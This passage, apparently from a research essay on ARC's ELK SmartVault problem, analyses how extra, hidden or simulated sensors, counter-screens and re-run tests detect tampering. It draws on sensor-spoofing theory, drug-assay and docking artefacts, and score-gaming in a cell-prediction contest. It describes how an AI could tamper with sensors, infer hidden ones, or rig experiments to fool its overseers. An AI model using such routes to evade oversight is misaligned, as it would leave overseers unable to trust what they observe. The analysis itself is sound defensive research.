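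Detecting an attack takes fewer uncorrupted sensors than correcting it. *Secure Safety Filter Design for Sampled-data Nonlinear Systems under Sensor Spoofing Attacks* (2025) uses a condition called *q*-sparse observability, which means that the state can still be worked out after any *q* sensors are removed. Detecting attacks on up to *q* sensors requires this condition, and 2*q*-sparse observability is enough to recover the true state. In the cart example, any single sensor is enough to work out the state, so one uncorrupted sensor will reveal an attack on two others because its readings conflict with theirs, but it can't show which readings are correct.

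The owner of a simulation-based oracle can discard any plan whose simulated sensors disagree, without working out what happened under it. But false alarms will also lead the owner to discard honest plans. If twenty sensors each independently raise a false alarm 5% of the time, this rule keeps only 36% of honest plans.

### Errors that pass every consistency check

A consistency check compares readings with each other and asks whether any possible state could have produced them all. An attacker can pass every such check by choosing a false but possible state and making the sensors show what they would show in it. In the linear case, the attacker picks a difference *d* and adds *Cd* to the readings, so the owner receives

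*Cs* + *Cd* = *C*(*s* + *d*),

which is exactly what honest sensors would record in the state *s* + *d*. More sophisticated checks make no difference, because any check that rejected these readings would also reject them when they were true.

To make one world state look like another, an attacker needs to control only the sensors whose readings would differ between them. Suppose a vault has twenty sensors, but a theft would change the readings of only four: a camera, a scale, a motion detector and a pressure plate. The rest measure things like humidity and corridor temperature. An attacker who controls those four can hide the theft completely. If the owner relies on a majority vote of the relevant sensors, they can be sure of outvoting only one corrupted sensor, rather than the nine they could outvote if all twenty responded to theft.

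Checks that look for disagreement between measurements catch most random faults and work well against clumsy tampering, because independent errors would add up to a plausible scene only by luck. They work less well against tampering that reproduces a whole scene, since coordinated errors from a single source agree with each other and pass easily. For example, a thief with a recording of last night's vault already has a complete set of consistent readings.

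### A replica corrupts no sensor

The theorem is about sensors that report false values. A replica leaves every camera working correctly, so there are no corrupted sensors to outvote. Let *z* be the difference between a vault with the diamond and a vault with the replica. If the sensors are all cameras and the replica looks perfect, *Cz* is zero and stays zero in every later round. The count on the left side of the condition is then 0, and adding a hundred more cameras wouldn't change it. Because 0 isn't greater than 2*q* even when *q* = 0, the condition fails even with no corrupted sensors, which Fawzi and colleagues describe as being unable to correct "0 errors".

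A sensor that responds to something other than light can raise the number of sensors able to tell a replica from the diamond. Cubic zirconia, a common imitation, is over one and a half times as dense as diamond, so a scale would detect a solid replica of the same size. That raises the number to 1, which is enough if nobody has tampered with the scale. Allowing for one corrupted sensor requires at least 3, so the owner would need two more.

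The count also depends on which replica the thieves use. Jewellers often test stones with a heat probe, because diamond conducts heat extremely well. Moissanite, another imitation, conducts heat well enough to pass many of these tests, and its density is within about 10% of diamond's. A scale and a heat probe that both detect zirconia might both miss a slightly enlarged piece of moissanite. So the owner needs sensors that distinguish the diamond from every substitute the thieves might use, including ones the owner has never heard of.

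Other assumptions of the theorem also fit the vault badly. The theorem limits the number of corrupted sensors, not the number of attacks, and a single large screen can corrupt ten cameras. The owner must know *A* and *C* exactly, but an owner who has extracted a camera and a scale from the unlabelled variables of a learned simulation may have got either sensor map wrong, and a mistake about where the pedestal is would affect both.

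### Two instruments, or one instrument twice

The replica seems to be a reason to choose different kinds of sensors. This fits what philosophers call the variety-of-evidence thesis, which holds that varied evidence supports a hypothesis more strongly than similar evidence, other things being equal. Bovens and Hartmann (2002) showed in *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments* that the thesis can fail when the instruments are unreliable.

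In their model, an instrument is completely reliable with probability *r*. Otherwise it is a randomizer, which gives a positive report with probability *a* whatever the truth is. A scientist tests one consequence of a hypothesis and gets two positive reports, either both from one instrument or one each from two independent instruments. The two instruments provide stronger support only if

1 − 2(1 − *a*)(1 − *r*) > 0.

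With *a* = *r* = 0.2, the left side is −0.28, so a single instrument is better. In Bovens and Hartmann's worked case, the hypothesis starts at 50%, and the consequence holds 90% of the time if the hypothesis is true and 10% if it is false. Two positive reports from one instrument raise the probability of the hypothesis to 80%, but one positive report from each of two instruments raises it to only 77%.

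This is because repetition also tests the instrument. A randomizer with *a* = 0.2 gives two positive reports in a row only 4% of the time, so two in a row suggest that the instrument works. When the reports come from different instruments, the scientist learns less about either one. The result makes sense for a camera that produces random noise when it breaks, since two clear pictures of a diamond are good evidence that it isn't broken.

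A camera with a screen in front of it is different, because it shows the diamond every time anyone looks. *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis* (Claveau, 2013) changed the model so that an unreliable source is consistently biased instead of random, and found that the thesis then largely holds. Applying the change to Bovens and Hartmann's figures reverses their result. The two independent instruments still give 77%, but two reports from one instrument now give only 65%, because the second report from a biased instrument adds nothing.

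*The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, a later paper by Claveau and Grenier, separates using different instruments from checking different consequences of the hypothesis. When sources were consistently biased, fully independent instruments always provided more support than a shared one, but checking different consequences sometimes provided less support than checking the same one again. Suppose the owner knows of two signs of a real diamond, each of which appears 33% of the time when the diamond is there and 1% of the time when it is gone. One camera looks for both signs. It is 75% likely to be reliable, and if it isn't, there is a 33% chance that it always reports a sign. On Claveau and Grenier's figures, one positive report raises the chance that the diamond is there from 50% to 79%. A second report of the same sign leaves it at 79%, but a report of the other sign lowers it to 67%. This is because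 a real diamond would show both signs only about 11% of the time, while a camera with this bias would always report both.

Claveau and Grenier conclude that the thesis is at best a rule of thumb with exceptions. *Varieties of Error and Varieties of Evidence in Scientific Inference* (2023) models reliable and unreliable instruments in another way and still finds exceptions, though in a smaller range of cases. For an owner worried about spoofing, the biased model is the closest match, and it supports using instruments that fail for unrelated reasons. Pointing the same camera at more features of the diamond is a poor substitute. Drug researchers similarly confirm a result with a second assay that works on a different principle.

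### Why ARC would not rely on more sensors

Christiano and colleagues are unwilling to rely on many sensors for two reasons. First, the approach may stop working once an AI's plans are sophisticated enough. Second, even if it kept working, that would be "at best an empirical contingency", which falls short of their worst-case standard. Their worst case includes an AI that incapacitates anyone sent to check the vault and writes the visitor's report itself.

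The other reason Christiano and colleagues give is that an owner who keeps installing sensors to protect the diamond from the building's own AI is in a race against it, because the AI's search adapts to each new check. They call this situation unnecessarily dangerous and unstable, and would rather not have powerful AI systems search for plans that fool people while withholding what the systems have worked out.

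The first reason matters little to someone who only needs good odds. Banks and power stations rely on empirical contingencies every day, and a sensor array that thieves could beat in principle may be adequate against actual thieves. The second reason is harder to dismiss because it applies even while the sensors are working. But it depends on a search that selects plans by their sensor readings, so it doesn't apply to an owner who picks a plan on other grounds and then checks it with twelve simulated sensors.

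### Hiding a sensor from the search

Some readers of ARC's report suggested avoiding the race by keeping one sensor out of the search. The planner picks actions whose predicted readings look best on the visible sensors. The owner then checks the predicted reading of the held-out sensor. If the camera shows a diamond but the held-out scale shows an empty pedestal, the owner rejects the plan.

The argument for this proposal is that the planner gains nothing by fooling the hidden sensor. Two plans that fake the camera's picture equally well get the same score, even if one also rigs the scale. If rigging the scale uses up time or equipment that could make the false picture more convincing, a plan that leaves the scale alone scores higher. This holds even if the planner knows about the scale, as long as the scale doesn't affect the score.

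Hiding a sensor is easier in a simulation. A real hold-out sensor has to sit somewhere in the building, but an owner with access to the simulated world state can wait until the search is over and then compute a virtual scale's reading or a camera view from any angle. Someone with only a predictor could use it to estimate what an uninstalled sensor would show. This is riskier, because every sensor in the predictor's training data existed. If the predictor has learned to infer which sensors are present, its output for an absent one may be meaningless.

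The usual objection to hidden sensors is that a capable model may infer them, either by detecting the device or by working out from records of the operators' behaviour where they would have put one. This does the most harm when plans are scored by a model that predicts what people would conclude. If people used the hidden sensor when they labelled the training examples, that model will predict their labels better if it also predicts the sensor's readings. The search will then favour plans that fool the hidden sensor too. Developers could train only on data from before they installed the sensor and leave out records of their own actions. But it is hard to keep a model from learning about a whole type of sensor when it has learned a lot about human technology, and a model that can't determine which sensors exist can still allow for all the likely ones.

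A plan can also fool a hidden sensor by accident. For example, a screen placed well in front of one camera may also block the view of a hidden camera beside it. This becomes more likely as the owner adds visible sensors of the same kind. With one visible camera, the easiest trick is to cover its lens, which a second, hidden camera will reveal. With twenty, it may be easier to make a replica, which will also fool a hidden twenty-first camera. A hidden scale or heat probe is much more useful than another hidden camera, because most ways of faking a picture don't also fake a weight.

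Extra sensors are also vulnerable to thieves inside the simulated world. Unlike the planner, which is indifferent to whether the owner is fooled, thieves want to fool the owner, so they have a reason to look for every sensor. One suggestion is to use information the thieves lack. If earlier pictures show a tiny flaw in the diamond and later ones don't, something has changed. This fails if the thieves have studied the stone closely enough to copy the flaw.

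Even a well-chosen hold-out sensor becomes less useful each time the owner acts on it. Suppose the owner is testing designs for the building's AI and doesn't know whether the design process produces mostly honest systems or mostly tampering ones. In the good case, 80% of designs are honest, 15% tamper in a way the hold-out sensor catches, and 5% tamper in a way it misses. In the bad case, the figures are 5%, 80% and 15%. The two cases start out equally likely. If the first design passes the hold-out sensor's check, the chance that it is tampering undetected is 19%. If the first design fails and the second passes, the chance for the second is 44%. After three failures and then a pass, it is 73%, because each failure is evidence that the process produces mostly tampering designs.

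That calculation holds even if the owner never learns how to get past the check. If each redesign responds to what the hidden sensor revealed, the sensor has become part of the search. The same happens if someone rejects a plan and reruns the search until one passes. A hold-out sensor is safest when used as an alarm that should never go off and that prompts a fundamental rethink if it does.

### What it costs to fake the readings

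The best general argument for adding sensors is that they can make the readings harder to fake without making the diamond much harder to guard. Keeping the diamond on its pedestal produces good readings on every working sensor at once, while faking the readings means accounting for each new sensor. If enough sensors require separate tricks, guarding the diamond becomes the easier way to get good readings.

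A fake takes as many resources as the least demanding set of tricks that together fool every sensor. Suppose guarding the diamond takes 60 units of resources. Covering one camera takes 5, a replica that fools any number of cameras takes 20, rigging a scale takes 15, and rigging a heat probe takes 35. Breaking into a recorder takes 50 and lets the thieves falsify the readout of every sensor connected to it.

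| Sensors | Cheapest fake | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 camera | Cover it | 5 |
| 3 cameras | Cover all three | 15 |
| 20 cameras | Make a replica | 20 |
| 3 cameras and a scale | Cover the cameras, rig the scale | 30 |
| 3 cameras, a scale and a heat probe, all on one recorder | Break into the recorder | 50 |
| The same five sensors, each on its own recorder | Cover the cameras, rig the scale and the probe | 65 |

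Going from three cameras to twenty adds only 5 units, because the replica limits how much cameras can add. One scale adds 15. Moving the five sensors to separate recorders also adds 15 without any new sensors, and this is the step that makes faking take more units than guarding.

The effort that faking and guarding take affects what a search finds, even if the search isn't designed to save effort. Suppose each unit of effort is one yes-or-no choice that a plan has to get right, so that a fraction 2⁻ᵏ of random plans succeed at something that takes *k* units. If faking takes 50 units and guarding takes 60, fakes outnumber honest plans by 2¹⁰, or about 1,000 to 1. If faking takes 65 units instead, honest plans outnumber fakes by 2⁵, or 32 to 1, but a search for the most perfect readings could still select the fakes.

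Two things can undo the advantage. First, guarding may take more resources. Against a well-equipped gang it might take 200 units instead of 60, so the sensors that were sufficient before no longer are. Second, a new trick may falsify many sensors at once. An AI that controls all the building's wiring can falsify an extra sensor with almost no effort, however hard that would be for a burglar.

Additional sensors make faking hardest when they measure a different property of the diamond from the existing ones, send their readings by a separate route, and play no part in choosing the plan. In a simulation, virtual sensors easily meet the last two conditions, so the main remaining threat is a substitute like the replica. Detecting a substitute requires measuring more of the properties that distinguish a diamond from other objects.

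However, each new kind of measurement needs its own sensor map. For a virtual scale, the owner has to find mass and force in the model's variables, and for a virtual heat probe, temperature and heat flow. A virtual X-ray instrument that checks how the carbon atoms are arranged would be very hard to fool with a replica. But to build it, the owner would have to find carbon atoms and their positions in the model, which is most of the work of writing F(*s*) directly.

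## Lessons from laboratory assays and virtual screening

Drug researchers have measured how much a second sensor helps, using hundreds of thousands of compounds. Their sensor is the assay, a laboratory test that turns a chemical event into something a machine can record. In a high-throughput screen, robots run one assay on a large library of compounds to find the few that block a particular enzyme. Researchers want to know whether a compound blocks the enzyme by binding to a specific place on it, but the readout is usually an amount of light.

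Beta-lactamase is an enzyme that protects bacteria by destroying penicillin. To test whether a compound blocks the enzyme, a chemist mixes the two and adds nitrocefin, which turns from yellow to red when the enzyme cuts it. A detector measures how fast the colour changes. If the colour changes unusually slowly, the compound counts as a hit.

### How a compound produces a false hit

At the concentrations that screens use, many compounds clump into tiny particles called aggregates. Enzymes stick to their surface and stop working. The assay's colour then changes slowly, as it would with a real inhibitor, but the clumps would disable almost any enzyme. McGovern (2002) examined 15 hits from laboratory and virtual screens against a variety of targets and found that they also inhibited several unrelated enzymes.

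Other compounds interfere with the light that an assay measures. In an assay where the working enzyme produces a glow, a compound that glows by itself can hide a real inhibitor. If a brighter signal counts as a hit, the same compound produces a false hit. Some assays rely on luciferase, the enzyme that makes fireflies glow, and a compound that blocks luciferase dims the signal whether or not it affects the intended target.

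*Identification of Novel Trypanosoma cruzi Proteasome Inhibitors Using a Luminescence-Based High-Throughput Screening Assay* describes a search for compounds that block the proteasome, which breaks down proteins, in the parasite that causes Chagas disease. The researchers first tested their assay on compounds known to cause trouble and found that luciferase was a weak point, so they built a second assay to detect luciferase blockers before screening 18,098 compounds. They also found that the substance they had added to measure one of the proteasome's active sites was apparently being cut at others too, so their interpretation of the signal was partly wrong even when no compound interfered with it.

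A luciferase blocker is like a screen in front of the SmartVault's camera, because the target is still working and the instrument fails to show it. A clumping compound is more like the replica diamond, because the enzyme has stopped and the detector correctly shows this, but the compound lacks the property the chemist was looking for.

### How many hits are false

*A high-throughput screen for aggregation-based inhibition in a large compound library* (2007) measured how often clumping compounds appeared to inhibit beta-lactamase. Feng and colleagues tested 70,563 compounds, each at seven or more concentrations, with and without a detergent that breaks up clumps. They found 1,274 inhibitors, of which 1,204, or 95%, clearly depended on the absence of detergent. They then bought 31 of the library's compounds separately and retested them by hand, confirming the original classification for 29.

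*Comprehensive mechanistic analysis of hits from high-throughput and docking screens against beta-lactamase* (2008) examined each of the other 70 hits using further assays, mass spectrometry and crystallography. Mass spectrometry can show whether a compound has bonded permanently to the enzyme, and crystallography shows where its atoms are. Twenty-five hits were beta-lactams, which belong to the same chemical family as penicillin and do block the enzyme. Another 12 were reactive compounds that bond to many proteins, and the remaining 33 either clumped or gave results that nobody could reproduce.

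Only 25 of the 1,274 original hits, about 2%, were the genuine inhibitors the chemists wanted, and those belonged to a family they already knew. The assay gave a false hit for fewer than 2% of the compounds that weren't genuine inhibitors, which isn't an especially high error rate. But genuine inhibitors made up only 0.04% of the library, so false hits outnumbered them 50 to 1. The detergent test reduced this to 45 false hits for 25 real ones, or 1.8 to 1.

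Jadhav, Ferreira and colleagues (2010), in *Quantitative Analyses of Aggregation, Autofluorescence, and Reactivity Artifacts*, found much the same for cruzain, an enzyme from the Chagas parasite. They screened 197,861 compounds under conditions where they expected glowing and reactive compounds to interfere, but only 1.8% of the hits glowed and 1.5% contained reactive or otherwise unwanted chemical groups. Adding detergent eliminated about 93% of the original hits.

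The beta-lactamase screen also missed some real inhibitors. The researchers in the 2008 study used a computer model of the enzyme to choose 16 compounds from the same library and tested them at higher concentrations. Two were modest inhibitors, and X-ray structures showed that both bound where the model had predicted.

### Why a second test works so well

The detergent test is a type of counter-screen. *Assay interference and off-target liabilities of reported histone acetyltransferase inhibitors* describes a version in which chemists run the beta-lactamase assay three times with 0.01% detergent and three times without. They classify the compound as an aggregator if the enzyme's activity differs by more than 30% and the difference is statistically significant. *Aggregating Behavior of Phenolic Compounds* reports that quercetin, a compound found in onions, inhibited the enzyme lactate dehydrogenase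 in plain solution but not after the researchers added detergent.

The counter-screen uses the same detector as the original assay and changes only the contents of the flask. An orthogonal assay measures the effect by a different physical principle, for example by using mass spectrometry instead of a colour change. Detergent was extremely effective because clumping caused nearly all the false hits, and chemists knew how to stop it without affecting the enzyme. Only the other methods identified the 12 reactive compounds.

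A compound that clumps in the first assay does not adapt to pass a second test with detergent. The screen selected compounds for their first reading, which explains why so many of the hits were false. Because it didn't select them for how they behaved in detergent, the second reading was still informative, like the hold-out sensor in the vault.

Chemists do adapt to assay results. After finding a hit, they make dozens of related compounds and keep the ones that score best, which can select for better clumping. In one project on the enzyme cruzain, they made compounds up to 500 times as potent as the original hit. Potency changed with chemical structure in an orderly way, which is usually a sign that compounds fit their target. Closer study showed that many of the compounds, including the original hit, could work either by fitting the enzyme or by clumping, depending on the assay conditions.

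*Evaluating Known Zika Virus NS2B-NS3 Protease Inhibitor Scaffolds via In Silico Screening and Biochemical Assays* lists more cases like this and recommends that chemists keep checking for false positives while they improve a compound. It also notes that some compounds inhibit cruzain in both ways and that some successful drugs clump at high concentrations, so failing the detergent test is not always a reason to discard a compound.

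### Models that learn the artefacts

To avoid laboratory work, someone could train a model on past assay results and use it to predict results for new compounds. Suppose the training data were the beta-lactamase results from before the detergent test. A model that learned only which compounds clump would correctly predict 1,204 of the 1,274 hits, while a model that learned only which compounds fit the enzyme would predict 25. Any training method that rewards accurate prediction of the readout would favour the first model. Repeating the original assay on the compounds it selected would seem to confirm its predictions, because those compounds would clump too.

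This is the problem of the direct translator and the human simulator, except that chemists can correct the labels. They could train the model on the results from assays with detergent, although 45 of the 70 remaining hits would still be false positives. They could also use the 25 confirmed inhibitors, but that is very little data for learning what fits an enzyme.

Researchers also train models on the output of other simulations. *Rapid traversal of vast chemical space using machine learning-guided docking screens* describes classifiers that were trained on the simulated scores of a million molecules and then pick promising candidates from billions without simulating each one. The method gives users statistical control over how often the classifiers wrongly predict whether a molecule would score highly in the simulation, but this guarantee doesn't cover whether the molecule binds. The researchers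 made and tested some of their candidates, and found one that binds to both of the receptors they were studying.

### Docking and the top of the list

These simulated scores come from docking, the most widely used kind of virtual screening. A docking program takes a three-dimensional model of a protein, tries a molecule in many positions in one of the protein's pockets, and estimates how strongly the molecule would bind. The score works like a virtual sensor, since the program computes it directly from the positions and charges of the atoms. The simulation contains only one copy of the molecule, so clumping can't occur, but a molecule can still get a good score because of errors in the scoring formula.

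*Modeling the expansion of virtual screening libraries* (Lyu, Irwin and Shoichet, 2023) examines how these errors change as the search grows. Between 2016 and 2023, the number of molecules that chemists could readily buy or order rose from 3.5 million to more than 29 billion. The researchers docked up to 1.7 billion molecules against each of three receptors, then drew random subsets of different sizes to see what smaller searches would have found. The scores of the 5,000 best molecules improved steadily with library size. The very best scores improved faster than this trend, and the researchers found on inspection that those molecules had scored so well because of weaknesses in the formula.

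For one receptor, the artefacts were molecules bent into shapes that would take too much energy to hold. For another, the program underestimated the energy needed to strip water from a molecule before it enters the pocket. Some molecules were modelled as the wrong tautomer, with a hydrogen atom in the wrong place. When 1.3 billion molecules were docked against this second receptor, over 98% of the top 100 had this tautomer error. Such artefacts almost disappeared below about the 100,000th place.

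Lyu and colleagues explain the pattern with a simple example. Suppose a fraction *a* of all molecules are artefacts that outscore everything else, and a laboratory can afford to test the top *K* from a library of *N*. The share of artefacts among the tested molecules is

min(1, *aN*/*K*).

With *a* = 0.001% and *K* = 100, artefacts take 10 of the 100 places when the library has a million molecules and all 100 when it has ten million. The larger library also contains more real binders, but they are further down the list, where nobody tests them.

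Correcting the formula for each known artefact helps, but the next one may be hard to anticipate. Artefacts are so rare that the trial runs before a large screen usually don't reveal them, and they differ from one protein to another. Lyu and colleagues therefore suggest a method that doesn't require knowing what the error is, which is to choose molecules from further down the list as well as from the top. They simulated picking 20 molecules from each of five ranges, namely places 1–100, 101–1,000, 1,001–10,000, 10,001–100,000 and 100,001–1,000,000. Applying both methods to the simple example gives these results:

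| Molecules in the library | Artefacts in the library | Share of artefacts in the top 100 | Share when picks come from all five ranges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 10 | 10% | 2% |
| 10 million | 100 | 100% | 20% |
| 100 million | 1,000 | 100% | 40% |
| 1 billion | 10,000 | 100% | 60% |
| 100 billion | 1 million | 100% | 100% |

In Lyu and colleagues' more detailed simulations, where artefacts don't always outscore everything else, spreading the picks reduced the share that were artefacts in large libraries from 100% to between 25% and 50%. The method resembles Armstrong's advice to settle for an acceptable future instead of the best-looking one. It works because the top million molecules in a screen of a billion may have nearly equal scores, so choosing a lower-ranked one sacrifices little in score. The last row of the table is close to current practice, since *Chemical Distance-Based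 Acceleration of Large Library Docking with ChemSTEP* reports that existing lists contain almost 100 billion purchasable molecules. A laboratory searching that many would have to spread its picks over more than the top million.

Larger searches can still be worthwhile. *The impact of library size and scale of testing on virtual screening* (2025) compared two screens against beta-lactamase, one of 1.7 billion molecules and an earlier one of 99 million. The larger screen had twice the hit rate and found more potent inhibitors. The researchers made and tested 1,521 molecules from it, compared with 44 from the earlier screen, which also gave them a much better estimate of how often a high score was right.

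### A second scoring formula

The computational version of an orthogonal assay is to rescore the top-scoring molecules with a different formula. Brian Shoichet and collaborators tried this on the large beta-lactamase screen, according to *Catching virtual cheaters* (2024), a post on the drug-discovery blog Practical Fragments. They used FACTS, a method that treats the effect of water differently, to rescore more than 1,400 molecules they had already made and tested. The two formulas gave a similar pattern of scores for most of the real inhibitors. FACTS marked 268 molecules as outliers, and 262 of those had no effect on the enzyme even at a high concentration.

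They then chose 128 high-scoring, untested molecules, 39 of which FACTS flagged as probable artefacts. None of the 39 inhibited the enzyme, but 51 of the other 89 did. Removing the flagged molecules would therefore have raised the success rate from 40% to 57% without losing any inhibitors, though 38 of the 77 false hits would have remained.

The choice of second formula matters. A method that simulates the energy of binding, which takes far more computing than FACTS, caught 37 of the 39 artefacts and rejected no real inhibitors. Another method for modelling water also took more computing than FACTS but did worse, catching at most 24 artefacts and wrongly flagging 9 real inhibitors. Two formulas can also share an error, for example if both score a molecule with a hydrogen atom in the wrong place.

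*On the Difficulty to Rescore Hits from Ultralarge Docking Screens* (Sindt, Bret and Rognan, 2025) reports a less encouraging result. None of the eight rescoring methods it applied to the tested hits from ten large screens could reliably separate binders from inactive molecules across all ten. The two findings are compatible. A second formula can pick out the rare molecules that exploit a specific flaw in the first, because the two formulas score them very differently. Most other false hits are ordinary molecules that both formulas rate somewhat too highly, so they don't stand out.

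### Models that predict cell measurements

Newer models are designed to predict the results of experiments on whole cells. In one such experiment, Perturb-seq, researchers reduce the activity of one gene, then count the RNA molecules from thousands of genes in each cell to see which other genes became more or less active. The Arc Institute, a research organization in California, holds an annual contest to predict such results. For the first contest, it measured about 300,000 human stem cells after reducing the activity of 300 different genes.

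According to Arc Institute's *Virtual Cell Challenge 2025 Wrap-Up*, the models didn't consistently outperform naive baselines across all the scores. Almost every model did worse than the baseline on one score, the average error over all genes. Turbine's *How did we get a regression model to the top of the Virtual Cell Challenge* reports that a simple model first described in 1970 led the rankings for a while and finished 15th among more than 300 final entries.

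High scores didn't always reflect knowledge of biology. One score tested whether a predicted response was closer to the correct measured response than to the responses for other genes. Let *pᵢ* be the predicted change in gene *i* and *tᵢ* the measured change, with distance Σ|*pᵢ* − *tᵢ*|. A team can multiply all its predictions by a large number *c*. If none of the predictions is exactly zero, the distance becomes

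Σ|*c**pᵢ* − *tᵢ*| = *c* Σ|*pᵢ*| − Σ sign(*pᵢ*) *tᵢ*.

The first term on the right is the same for every measured response the prediction is compared with, so only the second term affects the ranking, and it depends on the direction of each predicted change but not its size. Exaggerated predictions therefore tend to score better than cautious ones, which are close to zero and so resemble the weakest real response.

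The average-error score should have penalized this exaggeration. But as gmdbioinformatics (2025) explains in *Arc Virtual Cell Challenge part 2*, the organizers had capped the penalty, so predictions slightly worse than the baseline lost as much as wildly wrong ones. Some contestants multiplied their scores by transforming their data, and transformed random data sometimes outscored the top models. Arc replies that knowing these properties wasn't enough to win, because teams still needed real biological signal to identify which genes had changed. Correctly predicting the direction of a change is also an achievement, even if the size is wrong.

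Arc Institute's *The 2026 Virtual Cell Challenge* (2026) describes the next contest, which used six scores and withheld the measurements from six types of cell. Contestants had to predict how those cells would respond to gene alterations, having seen them only unaltered, which made the test much harder than the 2025 contest. In November 2026, Illumina, a maker of DNA-sequencing machines, announced that its CellularAI model had won against about 1,500 competitors. But a model can outperform its rivals without being accurate enough to replace an experiment.

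The 2026 task is to predict the profile that a particular laboratory procedure would record, so even a perfect entry could misstate which genes are active. The procedure can miss RNA that is present, so an active gene may show a count of zero. The winners of the 2025 contest designed part of their model to recover real gene activity recorded as zero. They also gave the model statistics on how often each gene changes in other experiments, because purely AI-based methods hadn't consistently beaten statistical baselines.

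### Running these tests inside an oracle

The user of a simulation-based oracle could run a simulated assay with and without simulated detergent. If the simulation computes the movement of individual molecules, clumps will form and break up as they would in a real flask, and the comparison should be about as informative as a real one. But if the model was trained only on past assay results, its training data may include few tests with detergent on compounds like the new one. Both readings then depend on the same incomplete data, so both can be wrong for the same reason.

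The success rates of these filters are also known only because chemists made and tested the molecules. An oracle's user could make and test a sample of ordinary compounds, then apply the measured error rate to similar ones. That rate would be less reliable for compounds unlike any in the sample, which a wide search tends to find.

The detergent test would also stop working as a hold-out sensor if an AI designed molecules to pass both it and the first assay. The AI would then favour any molecule that passes both, and in the beta-lactamase screen, 45 of the 70 compounds that passed both were false hits.

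The most important difference may be that docking programs label their variables. The program stores the element, position and bonds of every atom, and a chemist can display them on a screen. Lyu and colleagues could therefore find the misplaced hydrogen atoms behind the best readings by inspecting the simulated state, without an additional readout. In an unlabelled learned simulation, the same inspection would first require ontology identification.

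## Re-running the simulation to test a reading

The user of a simulation can stop it at any moment, copy the whole world state, change something in the copy and run it from there. The original state remains intact, so the user can repeat even a destructive test thousands of times, which nobody can do with a real vault.

Suppose the SmartVault's owner has a plan whose final picture shows the diamond, and wants to know whether to believe the picture. The owner could add a virtual sensor, inspect a copy of the vault, delete the diamond and rerun the simulation, choose new sensors at random, or look back through the simulation for a theft. ARC and the people who replied to its report discussed versions of most of these tests. Claims below about applying them to the vault are reasoned from the example, not taken from published results, unless a source is named.

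### A sensor that nothing can touch

The simplest test is to compute a second view. The owner picks a position and a direction, and a program calculates what light would arrive there. If thieves have mounted a screen in front of the vault's camera, the owner can place a virtual camera on the far side of the screen and see the room.

Placing the camera can be difficult. If the owner keeps the diamond in a steel drawer, a virtual camera inside shows only black because the drawer is dark. The owner also needs a virtual lamp. This means calculating how light would bounce around the drawer, separately from the simulation, so that no light is added to the simulated world for a thief to notice. If the plan lowers the pedestal into the floor, a camera at fixed coordinates will show empty air, so someone has to write a rule that finds the pedestal at every moment and keeps the camera pointed at it.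 Moving the camera also won't expose a good replica, which looks like a diamond from every angle.

Asking what an additional embedded sensor would have shown is different from using a virtual sensor, which measures the simulated state as it is. The Alignment Research Center's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals* considers an AI that searches for sensors and tampers with any it finds. The AI would have found and tampered with the additional sensor too, so the correct answer to the question is the false reading that sensor would have shown.

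### Inspecting a copy of the vault

In a forked run, the owner copies the final state, has someone or something inspect the vault in the copy, reads the result and deletes the copy. This allows tests that nobody would perform on a real diamond. For example, diamond burns to carbon dioxide when heated in pure oxygen, but cubic zirconia doesn't. The owner can burn the stone in one copy, cut it in a second and weigh it in a third, and a replica would have to pass all three tests to go undetected. The burning test works only if the simulation includes the relevant chemistry, and it can't distinguish the original from a laboratory-grown diamond, which would burn the same way.

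Adding an inspector to the copy is hard if the model's variables have no labels. It means setting a huge number of variables correctly, which is probably harder than recognising a person who is already there. It is easier to use the SmartVault's actuators, since the simulation already accepts commands to them. The owner can order a robotic arm to put the stone on a scale. The command and the reading both have known formats, so the owner doesn't need to find the diamond among the variables. The test still relies on trusting the arm and the scale, which the thieves may have rigged.

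Some proposals ARC received would have an AI design a new experiment for each suspicious case. In ARC's example, the AI walks the owner through building an X-ray machine, which shows that the room is empty. One version rewards the AI for finding experiments that the owner understands but whose outcomes the owner confidently predicts wrong. If the AI expects to find no such experiment, the owner takes that as a sign all is well. Another version combines a sensor with a deliberate disturbance, such as sending a bystander into the vault and filming what happens.

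The weakness of rewarding surprise is that a surprising result may have nothing to do with the diamond. An AI that understands the world much better than the owner can nearly always find something the owner is confidently wrong about, such as what happens when a thousand particular chemicals mix.

ARC's first objection to experiments in general is that possibly no experiment would reveal the problem. The tampering may extend to the sensors that record the result or to the actuators that carry out the experiment. ARC also imagines tiny machines that have taken apart everything in the room and replaced it with imitations. If someone broke an egg, the machines would make the sound of cracking and quickly produce a yolk. Even if an AI needs working sensors and actuators for its own purposes, it could have built other tools, or it could hide the information it needs inside a harmless-looking video.

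A simulation partly answers this objection, because the tiny machines are part of the world state, where a virtual sensor could record them. One defender of new sensors argued that sensors differ in only a few ways, such as signal type, wavelength and detector density, so a finite collection could cover everything worth measuring. That may be true, but the owner would also have to understand what the readings mean together, and could see an unfamiliar machine in great detail without knowing what it has done to the diamond.

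The second objection is that the experiment itself can do the tampering. An AI asked to expose a rigged camera could propose steps that rig the camera and then reveal it. In a simulation, the owner can check for this with a control, which ARC doesn't discuss. The owner copies the starting state, in which the diamond is known to be safe, and runs the same experiment there. If the experiment reports a theft there too, its report isn't evidence that the diamond was stolen. A control won't catch an experiment that the AI has designed to behave differently in the two runs.

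Real tampering might also be quicker to expose than fake evidence is to create, so the owner could look for short experiments that reveal a problem. ARC replies with an example in which an AI that spends 10*N* + 100 steps on tampering leaves work that takes *N* steps to undo. A simple attempt takes 200 steps and can be undone in 10. An AI that spends 3,100 steps leaves work that takes 300 steps to undo, which is longer than it takes to fake a problem from scratch. The most thoroughly rigged vault then looks no more suspicious than an untouched one. (ARC's own figure is 1,100 steps, but by its formula that work takes only 100 steps to undo, which isn't enough to make the point.)

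### Deleting the diamond

A removal test checks whether the picture depends on the diamond. The owner copies the simulation's state shortly before the camera takes its picture, deletes the diamond from the copy, and runs both versions forward. If both pictures show a diamond, the image must come from somewhere else. If the diamond disappears from the copy's picture, the camera is working and responds to whatever the owner deleted.

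The owner may have deleted something other than the diamond. Once someone has found the pedestal, it is fairly easy to write a rule that removes everything within ten centimetres of its top, but that rule would also remove a replica, and the picture would change in the same way. A rule that removes only diamonds would delete nothing if a replica were on the pedestal, which would answer the owner's question without a rerun. Anyone who can write this second rule can therefore compute F(*s*) directly and doesn't need the camera.

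The owner can run the same plan from two real recordings of the vault, one with the diamond on its pedestal and one from a day when it was at the jeweller's. If both runs produce the same good picture, the picture doesn't depend on the diamond. This test doesn't require finding the diamond among the model's variables or editing the state.

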